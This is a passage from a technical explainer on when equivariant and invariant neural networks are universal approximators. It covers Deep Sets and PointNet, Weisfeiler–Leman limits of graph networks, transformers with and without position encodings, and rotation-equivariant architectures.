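(10,000 − 18,000 + 2,700 + 8,000 − 2,124)/24 = 576/24 = 24.

A shallow PointNet can produce every term except p_2², and this term accounts for the whole failure. We have seen that such a network's output for (0,1,1,2) must be the mean of its outputs for (0,0,2,2) and (1,1,1,1). But p_2² is 36 for (0,1,1,2), while its values for the other two lists, 64 and 16, have a mean of 40. The formula multiplies p_2² by 3/24, so this gap of 4 becomes 1/2, which is exactly the gap for the product.

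With a readout, the first hidden layer can approximate t² for each number, the sum over positions gives p_2, and the readout squares it. For the three lists alone, one readout unit is enough, because ReLU(3 − p_2/2) equals 0, 0 and 1, the correct products. For all lists in a compact set, the readout takes p_1, …, p_4 as inputs and approximates the polynomial above. A trained network can use any totals that separate the lists, not only power sums.

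### How many totals are enough?

Theorem 1 allows an unlimited number of totals, often called pooled features. For lists of numbers, Manzil Zaheer and colleagues had already found a limit in their 2017 paper on Deep Sets. They proved that every continuous invariant function of n numbers in [0,1] has the exact form

f(x) = g(φ(x_1) + … + φ(x_n)),

where φ and g are continuous and φ has n + 1 outputs, the powers t^0, t^1, …, t^n. The power sums determine the numbers up to their order, and the numbers depend continuously on the power sums, so f is a continuous function g of the power sums. MLPs can then approximate φ and g.

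The sum of the zeroth powers is always n, so n features are enough. Wagstaff, Fuchs and colleagues (2019), in *On the Limitations of Representing Functions on Sets*, proved that some functions, including the maximum, need all n. If the maximum has the form above, then two lists with the same sum of φ have the same largest number. Replacing one copy of that number with 0 in each list changes both sums by the same amount, so the sums stay equal and the new lists also have the same largest number. Repeating this shows that the two lists contain the same numbers. The sum of φ is therefore one-to-one on lists in increasing order. Those lists fill an n-dimensional region, and no continuous map from such a region into a space of lower dimension is one-to-one.

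Approximating the maximum is much easier than representing it exactly. Wagstaff, Fuchs and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Approximation of Functions on Sets*, use a single feature:

(1/a) ln(e^(ax_1) + … + e^(ax_n)).

This approximation is never below the maximum and exceeds it by at most (ln n)/a. For four numbers and a = 100, the error is at most 0.014. A shallow PointNet without a readout has an error of at least 0.25 if the numbers range from 0 to 2. However, the feature e^(100x) becomes very large, reaching about 7 × 10^86 at x = 2.

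For other functions, approximation needs n features too. With two numbers between −1 and 1, take the target |x − y|. If there is only one feature, φ(x) + φ(y), the intermediate value theorem gives a number t between −1 and 1 with

2φ(t) = φ(−1) + φ(1).

The network therefore has the same output at (t,t), where the target is 0, and at (−1,1), where it is 2, so its maximum error is at least 1. The constant function 1 has a maximum error of exactly 1. With two features, p_1 and p_2, the target equals √(2p_2 − p_1²). Wagstaff and colleagues prove for every n that, with fewer than n features, no network of this form has a smaller maximum error than the best constant, however wide the networks for φ and g are. Their target function is the largest number minus the second largest plus the third largest, and so on.

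Trained networks may need fewer features on typical inputs. Wagstaff and colleagues (2019) trained networks to predict the median of a set of random numbers. The error fell as they added features and then levelled off. The number of features at which it levelled off grew roughly linearly with the size of the set but was smaller than that size. They suggest that the networks learned to estimate the median for the particular distribution of inputs, which doesn't require all the information in the set.

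One feature would always be enough if φ could be discontinuous. If the elements come from a countable list and none occurs twice, Zaheer and colleagues map the kth element to 4^(−k), so the base-4 digits of the sum show which elements are present. But detecting the 1,000th element requires 2,000 binary digits of precision. Like the fixed-size networks with special activation functions, this construction relies on more digits, here to reduce the number of features.

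When the elements are vectors instead of numbers, the known constructions need more features. The power sums in *On Universal Equivariant Set Networks* use every product of coordinates up to degree n, which gives 286 features for ten points in three-dimensional space. For n vectors with D entries each, this number grows like n^D if D is fixed. *Universal Representation of Permutation-Invariant Functions on Vectors and Tensors* (2023) proves that 2nD features are enough for every continuous invariant function, or 60 for the same ten points. The proof first handles lists in which one known continuous function takes different values on different vectors, such as points with different heights, and then removes this restriction.

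For lists of numbers, we can also do without pooled features by sorting the list and applying an ordinary MLP. An invariant function has the same value on a list and its sorted version, so universality follows directly from Pinkus's theorem. Sorting works less well for vectors because the sorted list can change abruptly. If we sort points in the plane by their first coordinate, (0.001, 0) comes after (0, 1) but (−0.001, 0) comes before it, so a tiny movement can make the output jump.

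### Equivariant outputs, one entry at a time

Now suppose the network has n outputs and must be equivariant under reordering. Width-1 convolutions separate all lists, but they cannot subtract the mean, because their outputs are f(x_1), …, f(x_n) at any depth. For example, their first output is the same for (1,2,6) and (1,0,0). The correct values are −2 and 2/3, so the error is at least 4/3 on one of the two lists.

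Pacini and colleagues therefore consider each output entry separately. Let ρ_i be the set of input pairs (x, y) for which every network f in the family satisfies f_i(x) = f_i(y). The entry-wise separation relation is the list ρ_1, …, ρ_n. The family is entry-wise separation-constrained universal if it can approximate every continuous equivariant function g that satisfies g_i(x) = g_i(y) for every i and every pair (x, y) in ρ_i.

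Width-1 convolution meets this definition. ρ_1 contains every pair of lists with the same first number, so the first output of a function that respects ρ_1 depends only on x_1. Equivariance then makes each of the other outputs the same function of its own input.

The first output of a function that is equivariant under reordering determines all the others, because swapping positions 1 and i turns it into the ith output. The first output only has to be invariant under the reorderings that leave position 1 in place. This turns a problem about equivariant networks into one about invariant networks. Pacini and colleagues use this reduction to prove that a network whose output layer is a width-1 convolution is entry-wise separation-constrained universal (their Theorem 3). In such a network, the ith output is a weighted sum of the hidden units at position i plus a constant. These units act as a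 fully connected readout for that position, so Theorem 1 applies.

The table shows what this means for n numbers with sum s. As before, PointNet means the version with Deep Sets layers. The third column describes the ith output, up to limits.

| Hidden layers | Output layer | ith output | Entry-wise separation-constrained universal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width-1 convolutions, any number | Width-1 convolution | f(x_i) | yes |
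| PointNet | Width-1 convolution | f(x_i, s) | yes |
| PointNet | PointNet | g(x_i, s) + Σ_j f(x_j, s) | no, for n > 2 |
| Width-1 convolution, then PointNet | Width-1 convolution | any continuous function of x_i and the unordered collection of the other numbers | yes |

The third-row network can approximate more functions than the second-row network, but it falls further short of what its separation power allows. Its output layer sums over all positions, which causes the same failure as in shallow invariant networks.

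The last row contains every continuous equivariant function. Segol and Lipman had already proved this case in *On Universal Equivariant Set Networks*, which uses the name PointNet for networks of width-1 convolutions. They showed that the ith output of every equivariant polynomial is a sum of terms x_i^a q_a(p_1, …, p_n), where a runs from 0 to n, each q_a is a polynomial, and p_1, …, p_n are the power sums. The network therefore needs only one layer that sums over positions. The first hidden layer approximates the powers of each x_i, the summing layer gives every position the power sums, and the second hidden layer combines them with x_i.

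In their experiments, networks of width-1 convolutions consistently did worse than the universal networks, which all performed about equally well. One task was to choose, from 50 items, the most valuable subset that stays within three budgets. Their theorem guarantees universality for this task at a width of about 316,000 features, but the universal networks learned it well in tests with at most 100. The bound may therefore be far larger than necessary.

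### When more depth stops helping

Practical networks often repeat one kind of layer instead of ending in a width-1 convolution. Pacini and colleagues prove that if the repeated layer can represent the identity, and adding one more copy of it does not change the entry-wise separation relation, then the network with the added copy is entry-wise separation-constrained universal (Theorem 2). If the added layer is a width-1 convolution, the network can already approximate every function that the separation relation allows (Theorem 3). Other choices of the added layer cannot enlarge this set of functions, because the relation is the same.

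In a network made entirely of PointNet layers, one hidden layer is enough for the ith output to separate any two lists that differ in x_i or in the unordered collection of all the numbers. No equivariant network can separate more pairs of lists, so adding a second hidden layer doesn't change which pairs the output can separate. By Theorem 2, the network with two hidden layers can therefore approximate every continuous equivariant function, which makes the usual Deep Sets architecture universal.

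Local filters require more layers. For example, if five inputs are arranged in a circle and the convolution filters have width 2, each output depends on two inputs when there is no hidden layer, and each hidden layer adds one more. With two hidden layers, each output therefore depends on only four of the five inputs. With three, each output can separate any two different lists of inputs, so by Theorem 2 four hidden layers are enough for every continuous function equivariant under shifts.

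Pacini and colleagues had shown in earlier work that separation always stops improving at some finite depth. As a corollary, repeating a layer enlarges the set of functions a network can approximate only up to some finite depth D. Beyond D, extra layers may still reduce the number of features needed for a given accuracy. The corollary does not give a value for D, and the depth at which separation stops improving is generally hard to find. Ordinary MLPs reach this point with one hidden layer.

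### Smaller hidden layers from normal subgroups

We can also keep a single hidden layer and change its symmetry. The regular representation has one coordinate for each member of the group G. A smaller layer has one coordinate for each coset of a subgroup H, so |G|/|H| in total. The coset gH consists of all products gh with h in H, and H is normal if ghg⁻¹ is in H for every h in H and g in G. In *On Universality Classes of Equivariant Networks*, Pacini and colleagues prove that if H is normal, networks with one such hidden layer are separation-constrained universal (Theorem 18). If H contains only the identity, this is Ravanbakhsh's theorem for the regular representation.

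The proof reduces the general case to that theorem. If H is normal, its members leave every coset in place, because hgH = g(g⁻¹hg)H = gH. Transforming the input by a member of H therefore doesn't change the hidden layer. If a member of H moves one input position to another, the two positions must have equal weights in each hidden unit, so the unit receives only the sum of their inputs. The cosets form a group that acts on these sums, and the hidden layer is the regular representation of that group.

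For example, let G be the six shifts of six numbers in a circle, and let H consist of the identity and the shift by three places. The hidden layer has three coordinates per feature and depends only on

y_1 = x_1 + x_4, y_2 = x_2 + x_5 and y_3 = x_3 + x_6.

The network can approximate every continuous function of y_1, y_2 and y_3 that is invariant under their three shifts. But it gives the same output for (1,0,0,0,0,0) and (0.5,0,0,0.5,0,0), because both have y = (1,0,0).

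The group of cyclic shifts is abelian, so all its subgroups are normal and the theorem covers every layer of this kind. When H contains only the identity, the layer is an ordinary circular convolution with filters as wide as the input. It loses no separation and still needs only n coordinates per feature.

For permutations, the PointNet layer also has one coordinate for each coset, with H consisting of the reorderings that leave position 1 in place. But for n > 2 this subgroup is not normal, because for some g the products ghg⁻¹ with h in H are the reorderings that leave position 2 in place. Only the identity leaves all the hidden coordinates unchanged, so the proof does not apply. A subgroup that is not normal can still give separation-constrained universality in special cases, but as we have seen, it does not for shallow PointNets.

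The normal subgroups of S_n help little here. Pacini and colleagues name only one besides the identity and S_n itself, the alternating group A_n, which contains the reorderings made of an even number of swaps. A_n has two cosets, so the hidden layer has two coordinates. For n > 2, A_n can move any position to any other, so the hidden units receive only the sum of all the numbers. The network is separation-constrained universal only because it cannot separate inputs with the same sum.

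For n = 4 there is another normal subgroup, which their paper overlooks. It consists of the identity and the three reorderings that swap two separate pairs, such as 1 with 2 and 3 with 4. The hidden layer then has six coordinates. This subgroup can also move any position to any other, so the network can again approximate only functions of the sum.

For ten numbers, a universal network with one hidden layer of this kind therefore needs the full regular representation, with 3,628,800 coordinates per feature. Width-1 convolution needs only ten coordinates per feature, and adding a readout makes it universal too.

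## What do these results say about graph networks, transformers and rotation symmetry?

Message-passing graph networks cannot distinguish all graphs, so they are universal only among functions that take the same value on graphs the networks cannot tell apart. Transformers can approximate every continuous function that is equivariant under reordering of its inputs, at least in average error, and with position encodings they can also approximate functions that are not equivariant. Rotation symmetry requires a different kind of hidden layer, because applying σ to each coordinate does not commute with rotation.

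### The Weisfeiler–Leman test

A graph consists of vertices and of edges that join some pairs of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if renumbering the vertices of one gives the other, and a graph network should give isomorphic graphs the same output. A message-passing network keeps a list of features h_v for each vertex v. Each layer replaces it with

MLP(h_v, Σ h_u), where u runs over the neighbours of v.

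The MLP is the same at every vertex. To produce an output for the whole graph, a readout sums the features of all vertices and applies another MLP.

The Weisfeiler–Leman test, also known as colour refinement, is an older method for comparing two graphs. It has four steps:

1. Give every vertex the same colour, or a colour for its label if the vertices have labels.
2. Give each vertex a new colour that depends on its old colour and on how often each colour occurs among its neighbours.
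3. Repeat step 2 until it no longer splits any group of vertices with the same colour.
4. Count the colours in each graph. If the counts differ, the graphs are not isomorphic. If they agree, the test cannot separate the graphs.

For example, the test distinguishes a path of four vertices from a star with a centre and three tips. After one round, the path has two vertices of one colour and two of another, while the star has three of one colour and one of another.

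Colour refinement cannot distinguish a cycle of six vertices from two separate triangles. Every vertex in both graphs has exactly two neighbours, so all vertices keep the same colour in every round, and both graphs end with six vertices of one colour. Similarly, if all vertices in both graphs start with the same features, they still have the same features after each message-passing layer, so the network gives both graphs the same output, whatever its width or depth. The six-cycle contains no triangles and the other graph contains two, so the network's triangle count is wrong by at least 1 for one of them.

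The same thing happens with any two graphs of equal size in which every vertex has the same number of neighbours. *Theory of Graph Neural Networks* (2022) reports that the test nevertheless separates all trees and, as the number of vertices grows, almost all random graphs. It also lists simple properties that message passing cannot determine, such as a graph's diameter and its number of cycles.

### What "universal" means for a graph network

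*On the equivalence between graph isomorphism testing and function approximation with GNNs* (Chen et al., 2019) connects this test with approximation. It proves that if a family of invariant networks can approximate every continuous invariant function, it also separates every pair of non-isomorphic graphs. Conversely, a family that separates all these pairs becomes universal once we add a few ReLU layers at the end.

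The converse is easy to prove if there are only finitely many graphs. For a graph G and each graph G′ not isomorphic to it, some network h has h(G) ≠ h(G′). The sum of |h(·) − h(G)| over these networks is 0 at G and positive at every other graph. A further ReLU layer turns this sum into a function that is 1 at G and 0 elsewhere, and weighted sums of such functions match any target.

Message passing does not separate all graphs, so it needs a more general theorem. *Expressive Power of Invariant and Equivariant Graph Neural Networks* (Azizian and Lelarge, 2020) gave the first approximation guarantees for practical graph networks, and *Expressiveness and Approximation Properties of Graph Neural Networks* (Geerts and Reutter, 2022) extended them to colour refinement. The extended theorem covers graphs with a fixed number of vertices and labels from a compact set. If a class of networks can combine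 its outputs through arbitrary MLPs, the continuous functions it can approximate are exactly those that take equal values on any two graphs the class cannot separate. As in the readout theorem, the final MLPs turn separation into approximation. Standard message-passing networks separate the same graphs as colour refinement, so they can approximate a continuous function if and only if it takes equal values on any two graphs that colour refinement cannot separate. With t layers, the same holds for t rounds of colour refinement.

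Networks can separate more graphs if they colour tuples of vertices. The two-dimensional test starts by recording whether the two vertices in each ordered pair are equal, adjacent or neither. It then refines each pair's colour by looking at how the two vertices relate to each vertex in the graph. Adjacent vertices have a common neighbour in a triangle but not in a six-cycle, so the test separates the two graphs after one round. (Some papers call it the three-dimensional test, because they use a weaker rule for refining the colours.) Colouring pairs takes more memory, since a graph with 1,000 vertices has a million ordered pairs.

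Geerts and Reutter also show that if a layer's formula can be written with k + 1 index variables, the layer's separation power is at most that of the k-dimensional test. Counting walks of three steps needs only two variables, because one can sum over neighbours three times and reuse the variables. Both example graphs have 8 such walks from every vertex. Counting triangles needs three variables, because all three vertices must be adjacent.

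### Random features

Attaching a random number to each vertex is a less computationally intensive way to separate more graphs. These numbers almost surely differ, so the network can use them to tell the vertices apart and check whether the two neighbours of a vertex are also neighbours of each other.

In *Universality and Approximation Rates of Graph Neural Networks with Random Features*, Gonon, Meyer-Brandis and Weber (2026) proved that message-passing networks with random features can approximate every measurable invariant or equivariant function on graphs of a fixed size, with probability as close to 1 as one likes. Their proof builds on the theorem of Leshno and colleagues. The output depends on the random numbers, so it is no longer exactly invariant. Averaging over several draws reduces this dependence and preserves universality.

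Finding one network that works for graphs of all sizes is harder. Nerem, Black and colleagues (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Random-Feature MPNNs Across Graph Sizes*, consider networks whose output changes by at most Lδ when every random number changes by at most δ, with the same L for all graphs. Networks that average over neighbours and vertices have this property. With this bound, rounding the random numbers to a finite set of colours changes the output very little, however large the graph is.

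Nerem and colleagues build pairs of large graphs from many copies of the six-cycle and the two triangles. They connect the copies so that if the test fails on one pair of blocks, it also fails on the whole graphs. With two colours, a random colouring gives each block in a pair a single colour with probability 1/1,024. As the number of blocks grows, this almost certainly happens in at least one pair. Therefore, no single network of this kind can approximate, at all sizes, a function that is 1 on one graph of each pair and 0 on the other.

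### Networks that take weights as input

The Weisfeiler–Leman test also limits networks that take the weights of another MLP as input. These networks are used, for example, to predict the input MLP's accuracy without running it on test data. Reordering the units of a hidden layer changes the weight matrices but not the function they compute, so most designs are invariant or equivariant to these reorderings.

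*On the Expressive Power of Permutation-Equivariant Weight-Space Networks* (Dayan, Eitan and Maron, 2026) proves that such networks are universal if the target depends only on the function the input MLP computes. The networks can approximate that function's value at any chosen point, so they separate any two weight settings that compute different functions. The readout theorem of Pacini and colleagues then gives universality.

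But some targets depend on the weights themselves, and for these the networks are not universal. Dayan and colleagues use two weight settings that the Weisfeiler–Leman test cannot separate, although their second-layer matrices have different ranks. For an example of this kind, take two hidden layers of four units and let the rows of the second weight matrix be

1100, 0110, 0011, 1001 in one MLP and 1100, 1100, 0011, 0011 in the other.

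Within each layer, all thresholds are equal. All weights from the inputs are equal, and so are all weights to the output. If we draw the ones in each matrix as edges, the first matrix gives a cycle of eight units and the second gives two cycles of four. Every unit has two edges, so the test cannot separate the two MLPs. Any network that respects the reorderings and passes messages along the weights therefore predicts the same rank for both. The ranks are 3 and 2, so its error is at least 1/2 on one of them. All units in a layer have the same value, so the two MLPs compute the same function and the example does not contradict the positive result.

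The networks do become universal if the thresholds within each hidden layer of the input MLP all differ, a condition Dayan and colleagues call general position. Sorting the units by their thresholds then puts the weights in a standard order, and an ordinary MLP can approximate any continuous function of the sorted weights. On a compact set of such inputs, the thresholds stay at least some minimum distance apart, so the sorting is continuous and the networks can approximate it too. Ties have probability zero if the thresholds come from a continuous distribution, but Dayan and colleagues warn that ties become more likely when an MLP's weights are stored with few bits.

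A different limit applies if the output is a new MLP of the same size as the input, because the target function may be too complex for an MLP of that size. Dayan and colleagues therefore let the network output eight MLPs and average them. When the task was to thicken handwritten digits, with each image stored as the weights of an MLP, the mean squared error of one architecture fell from 0.0196 to 0.0106. The best earlier method had an error of 0.0160.

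### Transformers without positions

A transformer takes a sequence of n tokens, each of which is a vector x_i with d numbers. An attention layer replaces x_i with

x_i + Σ_j a_ij V x_j, where a_ij = e^(Qx_i · Kx_j) / Σ_l e^(Qx_i · Kx_l).

The weights a_ij are positive and add up to 1 for each i. The matrices Q, K and V are the same at all positions, and layers used in practice add several such sums, called heads. A feed-forward layer then applies the same small MLP to every token. None of these operations depends on a token's position, so reordering the tokens only reorders the outputs. Without position information, the token "dog" has the same output in "dog bites man" as in "man bites dog".

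Yun, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2019) proved in *Are Transformers universal approximators of sequence-to-sequence functions?* that this symmetry is the only restriction if we measure average error. For any finite p ≥ 1, transformers can approximate every continuous permutation-equivariant function with compact support to any accuracy in the L^p norm. Two heads of size 1 and four hidden units in each feed-forward layer are enough for any n and d, but the depth is unbounded.

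The proof divides the input space into small cubes of width δ and replaces the target with a function that is constant on each cube. The feed-forward layers process one token at a time, but the correct output for a token can depend on the whole sequence. For example, the "I" in "I am happy" and the "I" in "I am Bob" may need different outputs. Yun and colleagues show that attention layers can give each token a number that depends on the whole sequence and is different for almost all sequences that are not reorderings of each other. The feed-forward layers then turn each number into the right output. The construction uses δ^(−d) + 1 attention layers to compute these numbers, which is 1,001 for d = 3 and δ = 0.1.

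Unlike Pinkus's theorem, this one bounds only the average error, and the proof makes use of this by leaving out a few cubes.

*A unified framework on the universal approximation of transformer-type architectures* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a condition for universal approximation that covers many kinds of attention, also for the L^p error. The condition is that the attention layers can give different values to all the tokens in any finite set of sequences, apart from sequences related by the symmetry. If the layer depends analytically on its parameters, checking two sequences at a time is enough. For standard attention, one attention layer is enough, given sufficiently many feed-forward layers.

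### What position encodings change

The usual way to remove the symmetry is to add to each token a vector that depends only on the token's position. Yun and colleagues proved that when these vectors are trainable, transformers can approximate every continuous function on a compact set, again in the L^p sense.

To see why, suppose that each token is a number between 0 and 1, and that we add 0 to the first, 2 to the second, 4 to the third and so on. The tokens now lie in separate intervals, so a token's value determines its position. Two different shifted sequences therefore can't be reorderings of each other, so any target function on the original sequences gives a function on the shifted ones that can be extended to a permutation-equivariant function.

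Relative encodings instead make the attention weight a_ij depend on the distance between positions i and j. *Your Transformer May Not be as Powerful as You Expect* (2022) proves that widely used transformers of this kind are not universal. If all tokens are equal, each attention layer averages n copies of the same vector. Because the weights add up to 1, the result is the same at every position, whatever the individual weights are. If the input is two equal tokens and the correct outputs are 0 and 1, the transformer therefore has an error of at least 1/2 on one of them. A modified attention layer whose weights need not add up to 1 makes the transformer universal, and it also improved performance in experiments on language, graphs and synthetic sequences.

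This example also applies to rotary encodings (RoPE), which rotate the vectors Qx_i and Kx_j by angles that depend on their positions, because the rotations also affect only the attention weights. The example concerns the largest deviation and does not rule out a small average error, because sequences of equal tokens have measure zero. Putting a special token at the start of every sequence also avoids the problem, since the attention weight on that token can depend on how far away it is.

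Researchers have not settled what RoPE allows in general. *Vocabulary In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2025) proves density for encodings added to the tokens, but the argument does not carry over to RoPE, whose rotations produce too small a family of hidden units. Another proof might still work. *Disentangling the Expressivity of RoPE* (2026) instead studies which formal languages a transformer with limited precision can recognise at every length. If the rotations repeat with a fixed period, which they do not in standard RoPE, these are the languages definable in a temporal logic about earlier positions and about remainders, such as whether a position is even.

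### Why rotations need different hidden layers

Applying σ to each coordinate commutes with reordering the coordinates, but not with rotations. For example, rotating (1, −1) by 45 degrees gives (1.41, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged. Applying the ReLU first gives (1, 0), which the rotation turns into (0.71, 0.71).

A different choice of hidden coordinates does not help. Suppose that each rotation acts on the hidden layer through a matrix M with ReLU(Mh) = M ReLU(h) for every h. Applying this equation to each h with a single entry 1 and zeros elsewhere shows that no column of M has negative entries. The inverse of M corresponds to the opposite rotation, so it has no negative entries either. This is possible only if M reorders the coordinates and multiplies them by positive numbers. M varies continuously with the angle and is the identity at angle 0, so it cannot reorder the coordinates.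 The multipliers must all be 1, because repeating the rotation until it completes a full turn must leave the coordinates unchanged. So M is the identity, and every hidden coordinate is invariant under rotation. But the only linear function of a list of points that is invariant under all rotations is 0, so the hidden layer is constant, and so is the network.

In 2024 Marco Pacini and co-authors classified the combinations of activation functions, representations and coordinates for which applying σ to each coordinate respects a symmetry. They found that if the symmetry group is connected and compact, as the group of rotations is in any dimension, nonlinear layers of this kind can only be invariant.

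Networks for molecules and other point clouds therefore apply σ only to quantities that rotations leave unchanged, such as distances. They can still produce vectors, for example by moving each point x_i to

x_i + Σ_j φ(|x_i − x_j|)(x_i − x_j),

where φ is an ordinary MLP. Rotating all the points rotates the result in the same way.

In 2021 Nadav Dym and Haggai Maron proved universality for several architectures that respect rotations, shifts and reorderings, including tensor field networks, whose features can be vectors and higher-order tensors. According to Pacini and colleagues, Chaitanya Joshi and colleagues extended the equivalence of Chen and colleagues to graphs whose vertices have positions in space. So here too, a network has to separate the orbits to be universal.

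Distances alone may not be enough for this if each point receives messages only from nearby points. Consider a regular hexagon and a pair of equilateral triangles that are far apart, all with sides of length 1. If the network links points that are less than 1.5 apart, every point has two neighbours at distance 1, and the graphs are again the six-cycle and the two triangles. Adding the angle between neighbouring edges separates them, because it is 120 degrees in the hexagon and 60 in the triangles.

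Another method, called a frame, rotates each point cloud into a standard orientation, for example by lining up its longest direction with the first axis, and then applies a network without rotation symmetry. But if a cloud is almost equally long in two directions, a tiny movement of one point can turn the standard orientation by 90 degrees. No continuous choice of orientation exists for commonly used groups, as Siegel, Hordan and colleagues (2026) recount in *Quantitative Approximation Rates for Group Equivariant Learning*. Weighted frames avoid this problem by averaging over several orientations, with weights that change continuously.

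### The cost of respecting a symmetry

Siegel and colleagues also compared how many parameters symmetric networks and ordinary MLPs need. They considered target functions of N inputs that satisfy |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ |x − y|^α for some α between 0 and 1. Deep ReLU networks can approximate these functions to an error of ε with about ε^(−N/(2α)) parameters, and no ReLU network can do better in general.

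Deep Sets networks with a readout achieve the same rate for permutation-invariant targets, up to a logarithmic factor. The proof divides the space of a single point into numbered cells and assigns the value (n + 1)^k to a point in cell k. The sum over all n points is then a whole number whose digits in base n + 1 are the numbers of points in each cell. These counts determine the point cloud up to reordering and a small error. To make this function continuous, the final construction uses 2dn + 1 pooled features for n points with d coordinates, or 61 for ten points in three-dimensional space. Transformers achieve the same rate for permutation-equivariant targets.

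If the target is also invariant under rotations, reflections and shifts, N falls by the dimension of this group, which is 6 in three-dimensional space. Networks that combine frames with Deep Sets and ordinary ReLU networks both achieve the lower rate, although nothing in the ReLU networks' weights enforces the symmetry. The table gives the number of parameters for α = 1 and an error of 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms.

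| Input | Symmetry of the target | N | Parameters, ordinary or symmetric network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten numbers | reordering | 10 | 10^5 |
| Ten points in space | reordering | 30 | 10^15 |
| Ten points in space | reordering, rotations, reflections and shifts | 24 | 10^12 |

Siegel and colleagues conclude that building in a symmetry does not reduce approximation power, and that it probably helps in practice by reducing the data needed and making training easier. *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures* (2025) reports a less favourable result by Nath and colleagues, who found that transformers can need excessively large models to approximate smooth functions in the worst case. The two results are compatible because the numbers in the table are also enormous. Siegel and colleagues show only that transformers do about as well as MLPs, and their theorem does not use derivatives beyond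 the first.

The rates also omit large constants. For a fixed number of points, treating all their orders alike can lower only the constant. Siegel and colleagues cite Zweig and Bruna's result that some functions of sets require exponentially larger networks if those networks process elements one at a time instead of in pairs. Deep Sets processes them one at a time, yet its rate in ε is as good as that of any ReLU network.
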